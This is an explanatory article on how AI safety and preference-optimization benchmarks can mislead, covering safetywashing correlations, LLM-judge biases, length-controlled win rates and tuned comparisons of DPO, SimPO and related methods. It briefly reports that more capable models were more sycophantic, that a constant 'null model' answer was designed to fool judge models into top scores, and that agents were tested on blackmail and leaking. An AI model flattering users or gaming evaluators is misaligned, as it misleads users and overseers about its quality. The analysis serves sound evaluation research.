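2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score per model. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, adjusting the scale where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer.
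4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and the safety score.

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place apart, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

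| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Chat answers, rated by a judge model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Chat answers, compared by people | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
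| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability.

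A correlation near zero means the benchmark measures something other than capability, though not necessarily something useful. A strongly negative correlation means more capable models did worse. This was almost inevitable for WMDP, since its score falls as a model learns more biology. The sycophancy result is more worrying because more capable models flattered more, even though the scoring method didn't make that inevitable.

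The choice of metric alone can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But for a simple right-or-wrong outcome, their Brier scores are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better even though the two are equally well calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they used a metric that isolates calibration.

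The Brier score works much better when researchers compare calibration techniques on a single model, because accuracy then varies less. The DPO papers that use MT-Bench partly avoid the same problem, since SimPO and DPO started from the same models and neither could score higher by using a larger one. A company that compares this year's model with last year's does not control for such differences.

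### Does a high correlation make a test useless?

A property that improves with capability can still matter for safety. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug doses benefits from fewer false answers, whether they come from special training or a bigger model. Ren and colleagues don't dispute this. They advise that developers shouldn't present such gains as safety research, and that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scale won't solve.

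But the advice assumes that scale will solve the correlated problems. A correlation of 0.8 shows that more capable models tend to rank higher, but it doesn't show that any of them is good enough to trust. A high correlation can also arise because the benchmark misses the property people care about, as Ren and colleagues concede in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about their paper. ETHICS is a plausible example. More capable models were better at recognizing moral considerations but also more sycophantic, so this ability evidently didn't make them behave better in every respect.

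The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. A commenter on the post argued that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability had no effect on the safety scores. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the correlations don't show a causal link and might not hold for later models, and called them "a practical starting point".

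Wang and colleagues saw two correlations shrink as they tested more models. Among their first nine models, the ability to recognize R-Judge's safe records correlated at 0.85 with MMLU scores. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm also disappeared, with the correlation going from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. Ren and colleagues had a larger sample of 26 chat models, but their smaller correlations are still uncertain.

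### What later studies found

Newer studies support the main warning, though the correlations vary by test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents choose dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between Chatbot Arena ratings and safety. Wang and colleagues compared models' general knowledge with how well they avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 with 21 models and −0.16 with 40, a difference within the margin of error.

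A misleading test can stay in use for years, as the bias benchmark BBQ has. BBQ asks questions about social situations, and in some of them the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, a model told only that Maria and John go to the gym together should decline to say which of them is strong. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the questions where the text does give the answer correlated at 0.77 with capability, and they criticized Google DeepMind for presenting those scores as a safety metric. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

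Removing the tests that track capability doesn't leave a consistent measure of safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data for nine benchmarks with little link to capability. Most of them correlated only weakly with one another, though three jailbreak tests correlated strongly with each other.

Averaging several benchmarks into one safety score may not rank models reliably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how well models' positions on such an average would hold up with other benchmarks and other software around the model. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The average could therefore be anywhere from nearly worthless to quite reliable, and Gringras concludes that the data don't support using a single index to decide whether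 to deploy a model.

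## What do the tests used in preference optimization papers reward?

The papers that introduced DPO and its best-known successors mostly measured whether a judge preferred the new model's answers, and almost every one set up the comparison differently.

IPO changes the DPO loss so that training aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the two answers, not an ever wider one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. *ORPO* (2024) combines SFT and preference training in one step. SimPO rewards an answer for its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Neither ORPO nor SimPO needs a reference model. These are the main tests in the five original papers:

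| Method | Models trained | Test | Metric | Judge or scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | GPT-2-large | Film reviews | Reward at a given distance from the reference model | Sentiment classifier |
| DPO | GPT-J | Reddit posts, news articles | Win rate against human-written summaries | GPT-4 |
| DPO | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic's dialogue data | Win rate against the data's preferred answers | GPT-4 |
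| IPO | None | Toy problems with 3 or 4 possible answers | Probability of each answer | None |
| KTO | Pythia (1.4B–12B), Llama (7B–30B) | Prompts from three preference data sets | Win rate against the answers used for SFT | GPT-4 |
| KTO | Mistral-7B after SFT | MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, BBH | Share correct | Answer key or program tests |
| ORPO | OPT (125M–1.3B) | Two preference data sets | Win rate against SFT, PPO and DPO | The team's own reward model |
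| ORPO | Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 1 and 2 | Raw win rate | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo |
| ORPO | Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | Rating from 1 to 10 | GPT-4 |
| SimPO | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Raw and length-controlled win rate | GPT-4 Turbo |
| SimPO | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | Win rate | GPT-4 Turbo |
| SimPO | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | Rating from 1 to 10 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo |

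The paper that introduced IPO tested it only on toy problems and trained no language model. In those problems, DPO could push an answer's probability to 0 or 1 no matter how strong the penalty for moving away from the reference model, while IPO stayed closer to that model. These results are a reason to try IPO on language models, but they aren't evidence that it makes them better.

### Who chose the comparison

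Rafailov and colleagues set up all of DPO's comparisons themselves, using public texts and their own scoring rules. Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same for chat answers but added public tests of knowledge, maths and code. The ORPO team trained a reward model to judge its smallest models and used public benchmarks for the larger ones. Meng and colleagues relied mainly on public chat benchmarks and reran the rival methods.

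The DPO and KTO papers use similar tests. Both teams trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with preferred answers from the data. In the DPO paper, the trained model won more than half of these comparisons. In the KTO paper, no Pythia model reached 50%, and preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The teams used different data and gave the judge different instructions, so neither result refutes the other. But someone who read only the DPO paper would expect DPO to help a small model much more than someone who read only the KTO paper would.

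*ORPO* and *SimPO* both report results for ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and the results agree well. The better of the two Mistral models in *ORPO* had a raw win rate of 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and a rating of 7.32 on MT-Bench. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with ORPO for *SimPO*, they got 12.2% and 7.3. Unlike *ORPO*, they ran SFT first, so the agreement may be partly luck. Readers can make this check only because both teams used public benchmarks.

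A public benchmark also lets a team copy its rivals' scores from the leaderboard, as the ORPO team did for Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO. ORPO scored 12.2% and Zephyr 11.0%, but each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 1.2-point lead is smaller than its own standard error of about 1.4 points. The two models were also trained on different data. The team ran DPO on Llama-2 as well, but the model's output was too poor to evaluate. They count this in ORPO's favour, but Zephyr's score suggests that something went wrong with the run.

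### How AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench produce a score

| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 everyday instructions | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Average probability that the judge prefers the model |
| Arena-Hard | 500 mostly technical problems | Answers from an older GPT-4 | Win rate estimated from 1,000 verdicts |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions in eight categories | Nothing | Average rating from 1 to 10 |

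On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo also generated. The two answers appear in random order, and the judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions is the raw win rate. Teams choose how their own models sample answers. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several DPO variants, used a temperature of 0.7 and allowed up to 4,096 tokens per answer.

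Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the problem, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale. It compares them again in the opposite order, because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. A statistical model then assigns each language model a strength, and the chance of one beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. The final score is the estimated chance of beating the older GPT-4.

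MT-Bench's judge rates each answer in a conversation without comparing it to a rival answer. Meng and colleagues suspect that the test separates methods poorly because of this scoring method and the small number of questions.

### Taking length out of the win rate

Judges tend to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed and compared the results with its normal answers. Its raw win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. A team could therefore gain 14 points over an even split by adding one sentence to the prompt.

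Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They modelled the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

- $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. It is negative for a weaker model.
- $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences.
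- $\tanh$ squeezes the length difference into the range from −1 to 1, so that extra length matters less and less.
- $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge's verdicts about this model.
- $\gamma_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi$ how much this matters for the comparison.
- $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate $\gamma_x$ for every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard.
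2. Fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ to the verdicts on one model. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length difference to zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the whole length term disappears.
4. Calculate the remaining probability for each instruction and average:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

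Suppose a model has $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 0.8$, and the test has two instructions. On the first, the instruction term is 0.2 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is $0.8 \times 0.76 = 0.61$, and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.31) = 58\%$. Removing the length term lowers this to $\sigma(-0.3) = 43\%$. On the second, the instruction term is −0.4 and the answer is half a standard deviation longer, so removing the length term lowers the chance from 37% to 29%. The average win rate drops from 47% to 36%.

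With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. The correction also changed the leaderboard. A DPO-trained Mistral model, whose entry used the best of 16 answers to each prompt, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, more than twice the 15.8% of GPT-4's June 2023 version. Its answers were on average more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After the correction, the Mistral model had 30.0% and GPT-4 had 30.2%.

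The correction assumes that answers are best compared at equal length, which isn't always true. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide what judges reward into qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which does. A user who wants a thorough answer may have good reason to prefer the longer one.

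### The same models under four scores

The choice between raw and length-controlled win rates can reverse a comparison, and so can the choice of benchmark. These are results from Meng and colleagues for Mistral-7B-Instruct, including CPO, another DPO variant:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
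| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 7.6 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 23.6 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 7.7 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 28.8 | 22.6 | 7.5 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 | 7.6 |

CPO leads DPO by 3.9 points on the raw win rate but trails it by 3.0 on the length-controlled win rate. Both scores come from the same answers and verdicts, so the reversal must come from the metric. CPO also beats SimPO on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's and suggest that Arena-Hard, which had no length control, may favour longer answers.

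ORPO leads DPO by 4.5 points on Arena-Hard, but DPO leads ORPO by 2.3 points in length-controlled win rate. A paper could therefore favor either method by reporting only one of these results. By the simple formula for standard errors, each lead is less than two standard errors, so neither is convincing by itself.

Tests with correct answers can favour a different method from chat tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a Mistral model on the UltraFeedback preference data, and it solved 53.5% of the maths problems in GSM8K when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. Meng and colleagues trained a similar Mistral model on the same data, and KTO scored 2 points lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test. KTO may well be better for maths and slightly worse for chat, at least with the settings these teams used.

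### A constant answer with a top score

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested "null models", programs that give the same answer to every prompt. A person would give such a program a win rate of zero. Constant answers that merely praised themselves did get less than 1% on AlpacaEval 2. But one that the team had designed to mislead the judge did as well as the best real models of the time, or better:

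| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model (before October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues designed the answer without using the benchmarks' own prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented this. Length control made the result worse, adding almost 10 points to the null model's raw win rate of 76.9% on AlpacaEval 2 because the constant answer was short.

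The null model experiment shows that a high score alone doesn't prove that a model answered the questions. This doesn't mean that preference optimization teams got their scores by cheating. Anyone who read a few of the null model's answers would have noticed the problem, and nobody would train a model to behave this way by accident. The scores in the table all come from one judge, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so we can't infer from them how easily such an answer would get a high score from newer judges.

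### Style against substance

A more common risk is that a model learns a style that judges like without becoming more useful. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested for this with SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing benchmarks with more than 150,000 test items. Each item has a correct answer, and there are separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

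They took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each after SFT on a different data set, and measured what DPO added:

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

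DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score, but the model's world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points, and the changes in its instruction-following scores were all within the margin of error. A reader who saw only the Arena-Hard result would have missed the loss and would probably have expected a larger gain on other tests.

Safety rose in all three models, and it rose most in the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard, even though the paper's abstract says that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of safety. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but these results don't show that DPO improved only style.

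Feuer and colleagues then altered the Magpie model's answers after DPO and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score it lost:

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that scores 40 would still score about 35 if every answer contained an error, but less than 2 if every answer were sarcastic. For someone who relies on the answers, the errors are clearly worse. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers changed one fact per answer but rewrote the whole answer to make it sarcastic, so the judge had many more chances to detect the sarcasm. They also used GPT-4o mini as a cheaper substitute for the usual judge, and a stronger judge might have detected more of the errors.

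Their other evidence for a style bias is weaker. When they asked four judge models to rate style, correctness and other qualities separately, the style ratings ranked the models in exactly the same order as the overall verdicts. But the correctness ratings also had a correlation of 0.91 with the overall verdicts. A judge that favors an answer may rate it highly on everything, in which case these correlations can't show which quality decided the verdict. In a more revealing check, they replaced Arena-Hard's technical problems with questions from non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models barely changed. This suggests that the verdicts depend only modestly on knowledge of the subject.

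### Is world knowledge honesty?

Feuer and colleagues, who are critics themselves, built SOS-Bench by choosing 19 benchmarks and how to group them, and they recommend that reviewers ask for tests like it. They weren't promoting a rival to DPO, so they had less reason to favour one training method, but their choice of tests still affects the conclusion.

The grouping matters most for honesty. Feuer and colleagues define one model as more honest than another if it does significantly better on tests of world knowledge. They argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it, but concede that honesty involves more than knowledge.

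Under this definition, a model that knows the right answer but tells users what they want to hear would count as honest, because a knowledge test gives it no reason to flatter. Ren and colleagues' work on safetywashing suggests that this problem is real, since more capable models in their sample were more sycophantic. The definition would also label a small model dishonest even if it readily admits how little it knows. A company could raise this "honesty" score just by training a larger model.

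The fall from 23.6 to 21.8 is therefore good evidence that DPO made the Magpie model lose some knowledge, but not that the model became less honest. To measure honesty, researchers would have to find out what a model treats as true and check whether it says so when a user would prefer a different answer.

### Do human votes vindicate the judges?

Defenders can reply that these benchmarks predict what people like. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking by human votes on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 with length control. The improvement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but both correlations are very high.

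When Meng and colleagues used SimPO to train Google's Gemma-2-9B, the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. On Chatbot Arena, it moved from 36th to 25th place and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. People unconnected with the paper preferred the new version, so the improvement did not come only from the judge's biases.

The size of the improvement is less certain. On AlpacaEval 2, the 9-billion-parameter model was 17 points ahead of a GPT-4 Turbo version from April 2024, but on Chatbot Arena it ranked below 24 other models. A high correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 very different models mostly shows that a benchmark can tell strong models from weak ones. The correlation can stay high even if the benchmark greatly overrates a few models whose training taught them what judges like.

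Human votes are also affected by style, so Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, applies much the same regression to them to separate the effect of style from that of the model. Feuer and colleagues found that for eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests that have correct answers. With only eight models, though, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the difference could be due to chance.

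Votes are a reasonable measure if a paper claims that people will like the model's answers better. They are much weaker evidence that the model is more truthful or safer, because voters often can't check a fact and rarely see the harm an answer might do.

### Judges that share a family with the training data

A judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Dubois and colleagues repeated their evaluation with three judges, always comparing the tested model with GPT-4 Turbo:

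| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and none preferred its own answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. But Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it. It also gave the other three models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, by about 7 points on average, so roughly 6 points could be self-preference. This estimate comes from one judge and one model, but 6 points is about as large as the gains that preference optimization papers report.

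The bias can also reach a model through its training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text written by a model related to the judge. It counted two models as related if they were the same model, if one had inherited from the other, or if they belonged to the same family. This bias was harder to detect than those researchers already knew about.

Preference optimization has a similar arrangement. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, which the KTO, ORPO and SimPO papers all used for training, and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo then judged many of the results. A model that only labels answers might pass on its preferences less strongly than one that writes them, but the risk seems real. It mainly affects comparisons with an SFT model that was not trained on those ratings. If two methods train on the same ratings, both benefit, and the gap between them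 grows only if one learns the judge's preferences better.

The SimPO paper allows a rough check of whether preferences shared by labeller and judge explain SimPO's lead over DPO. For the two Instruct models, Meng and colleagues replaced GPT-4's ratings with a small reward model, PairRM, which chose the best and worst of five answers. SimPO's average lead on AlpacaEval 2 was about 5 points with either kind of label. Shared preferences therefore probably don't explain that lead, unless PairRM had itself learned GPT-4's preferences.

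Researchers have replaced many of the judges from these experiments but kept the basic approach. Gorbatovski and colleagues' 2026 comparison of DPO variants still relies on a judge model's win rates, and the recent judges tested in *MM-JudgeBias* still tend to rate wordier answers higher. Some newer alignment work uses a broader mix of tests. For example, Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers uses public benchmarks, a held-out benchmark and simulated conversations. A polished style alone would be unlikely to pass all of those tests, although a judge model still scores the conversations.

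## Do the successors of DPO beat it when all are tuned alike?

In 2024, Meng and colleagues, who invented SimPO, reported that it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. They trained the models for both methods themselves. Since then, other researchers have compared DPO and its successors under common conditions. In the most careful of these comparisons, most of SimPO's lead disappears, mainly because DPO does better than it did in the SimPO paper.

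### What SimPO changes

SimPO's loss has the same outer form as DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a target margin. The other symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss.

DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the model being trained than under the reference model. SimPO drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. It also adds a margin, so the preferred answer has to be ahead by $\gamma$ before the loss falls to 0.693, which is where DPO's loss starts.

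A pair can be largely learned under the DPO loss but still count as wrong under the SimPO loss. In the earlier example with two summaries, the trained model gave the good one a log-probability of −40 and the poor one −45, and the DPO loss had dropped to 0.403. Suppose the good summary has 20 tokens and the poor one 30. Their average log-probabilities per token are then −2.0 and −1.5, so the poor summary is still more likely per token. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is −4 + 3 − 1 = −2, and the SimPO loss is 2.127.

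Meng and colleagues had a good argument for their version. DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since SFT, whereas a model generates text according to the probability itself. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. But we can't infer the size of the benefit from an argument like this.

### Eight methods in one pipeline

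Gorbatovski and colleagues trained eight methods in the same way:

1. They fine-tuned a base model on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, so that every method started from the same SFT model.
2. They trained copies of that model with each method on the same 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback.
3. For most methods they tried at least six values of $\beta$ with three or four learning rates each.
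4. They reported each method's best run.

The researchers compared the methods on two Llama models and Mistral-7B, and ran a similar comparison on maths problems with two Qwen models. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The team had published an alignment method of its own but didn't include it, so it had no obvious reason to favour any of the methods tested.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, whose losses depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise methods. They push the preferred answer's score up and the other one's down separately. These are the results that Gorbatovski and colleagues got for Llama 3.1 8B, with approximate 95% intervals:

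| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 10.3 ± 1.1 | 5.4 ± 1.4 | 2.6 ± 0.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 ± 1.5 | 23.7 ± 2.5 | 19.0 ± 1.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 ± 1.6 | 24.4 ± 2.5 | 19.1 ± 1.6 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 ± 1.5 | 25.6 ± 2.5 | 21.5 ± 1.9 |
| ORPO (modified) | Pairwise | 28.3 ± 1.4 | 28.6 ± 2.6 | 20.9 ± 2.0 |
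| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 ± 1.5 | 19.0 ± 2.3 | 17.3 ± 1.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 ± 1.6 | 18.7 ± 2.3 | 15.1 ± 1.6 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 ± 1.6 | 18.9 ± 2.3 | 15.2 ± 1.6 |
| ASFT (modified) | Pointwise | 20.8 ± 1.5 | 16.3 ± 2.2 | 13.5 ± 1.6 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". This slightly understates the results of the other pairwise methods, since IPO, SimPO and ORPO each scored higher than DPO in all three columns.

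Most of these leads could easily be chance. The exception is ORPO's raw win rate, which is 4.9 points above DPO's, or 2.7 standard errors. But that is the largest of the table's 21 comparisons with DPO, and it shrinks to 1.4 points when length is controlled. It also depends on one good run. When the team averaged the length-controlled scores from each method's three best settings, ORPO had 25.7%, DPO 26.2%, SimPO 27.0% and IPO 27.1%.

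The other experiments don't favour the successors either. On Llama 3.2 3B, DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate, 11.4%, and all eight methods were within about a point of each other. On MT-Bench, with Kimi K2.5 as judge, SimPO and DPO tied at 5.31 on the 8B model. On the maths tests, which needed no judge model, SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points on both Qwen models, although the team had tuned an extra setting for it. Most of that gap on the larger Qwen model came from one of the six tests.

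So it is fair to call the pairwise methods "similar", but IPO or SimPO could still have a real lead of a point or two at 8B. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, because the team trained each setting only once.

The tuning was only roughly equal here too. On Llama 3.1 8B, the team tried 7 settings for SimPO, 18 for DPO, 24 for ORPO and 36 for NCA. It chose each method's best setting by its AlpacaEval 2 score and then reported that score, so the winner's curse inflates every method's result. SimPO probably gained least from this because it had the fewest tries. NCA still finished well behind despite having the most.

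### How much of SimPO's lead is left?

Measuring how much a method's gain shrinks requires the same metric and the same baseline in both comparisons. The Arena-Hard scores in *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, can't be used for this because they came from a different judge model than those in the SimPO paper.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' results do qualify for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. So do those in *AlphaPO* (2025), which introduced a generalized version of SimPO and reran both SimPO and DPO. Its tests used the two Instruct models, which had already been through instruction training before preference optimization. The leads on AlpacaEval 2 are length-controlled:

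| Starting model | Test | Lead reported for SimPO (points) | Lead in the later comparison (points) | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | Under 0.6 | Over 90% |
| Llama-Base (8B) | AlpacaEval 2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 78% |
| Llama-Base (8B) | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| Mistral-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 5.3 | 7.8 | −46% |
| Mistral-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 4.7 | 6.7 | −43% |
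| Llama-Instruct (8B) | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 35% |
| Llama-Instruct (8B) | Arena-Hard | 1.2 | −1.3 | 208% |

The first three rows come from Gorbatovski and colleagues and the other four from *AlphaPO*.

In the Mistral-Base row, SimPO could have led DPO by at most about 0.6 points, because SimPO scored 23.1% and DPO beat every pointwise method, including one that scored 22.5%. This row matches the original experiment most closely, with the same base model, data sets and benchmark. The Llama-Base rows match slightly less closely because Meng and colleagues used Llama 3 and the later team used Llama 3.1.

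The Llama-Base figures are also uncertain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the shrinkage runs from about 22% to 134% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 31% to 102% on Arena-Hard. The last row of the table means very little because both leads are smaller than the chance error.

On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues measured 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues later got 23.1% for SimPO and at least 22.5% for DPO. Meng and colleagues had tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, while Gorbatovski and colleagues tried six. The best was 0.005, which ties the model very loosely to the reference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best value was even lower, at 0.003. Other parts of the pipeline may have helped DPO too, but SimPO went through the same pipeline and gained much less.

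On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO's lead over DPO grew, and much of the change again came from a lower DPO score. *AlphaPO* reports only 22.0% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.8% in the SimPO paper. SimPO's score also dropped, but by half as much. AlphaPO builds on SimPO, so its team had more reason to get SimPO right than DPO. Still, the Arena-Hard intervals for SimPO and DPO are far from overlapping, and nobody has shown that better tuning of DPO would close the gap on this model.

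### The case for SimPO

SimPO clearly won one part of Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison. On Mistral-Base, it had the highest Arena-Hard score of all eight methods, 22.3%. IPO, which had the best length-controlled win rate on that model, scored 15.9%.

Gemma-2-9B also rose in Chatbot Arena's human voting after SimPO training, which is good evidence that SimPO can improve a strong model in ways people notice. But the comparison was with the model before this training, so it doesn't show that SimPO beats DPO. A DPO version trained on the same data might have risen just as far.

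SimPO may be easier to tune, which matters to anyone without hundreds of GPU-days for tuning. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with many settings of each method and used a separate reward model to score the answers. When they compared the best run of each method, SimPO won 51% of the prompts and DPO 48%. When they compared runs at the 75th percentile, which did better than three quarters of the others with the same method, DPO won only 44%.

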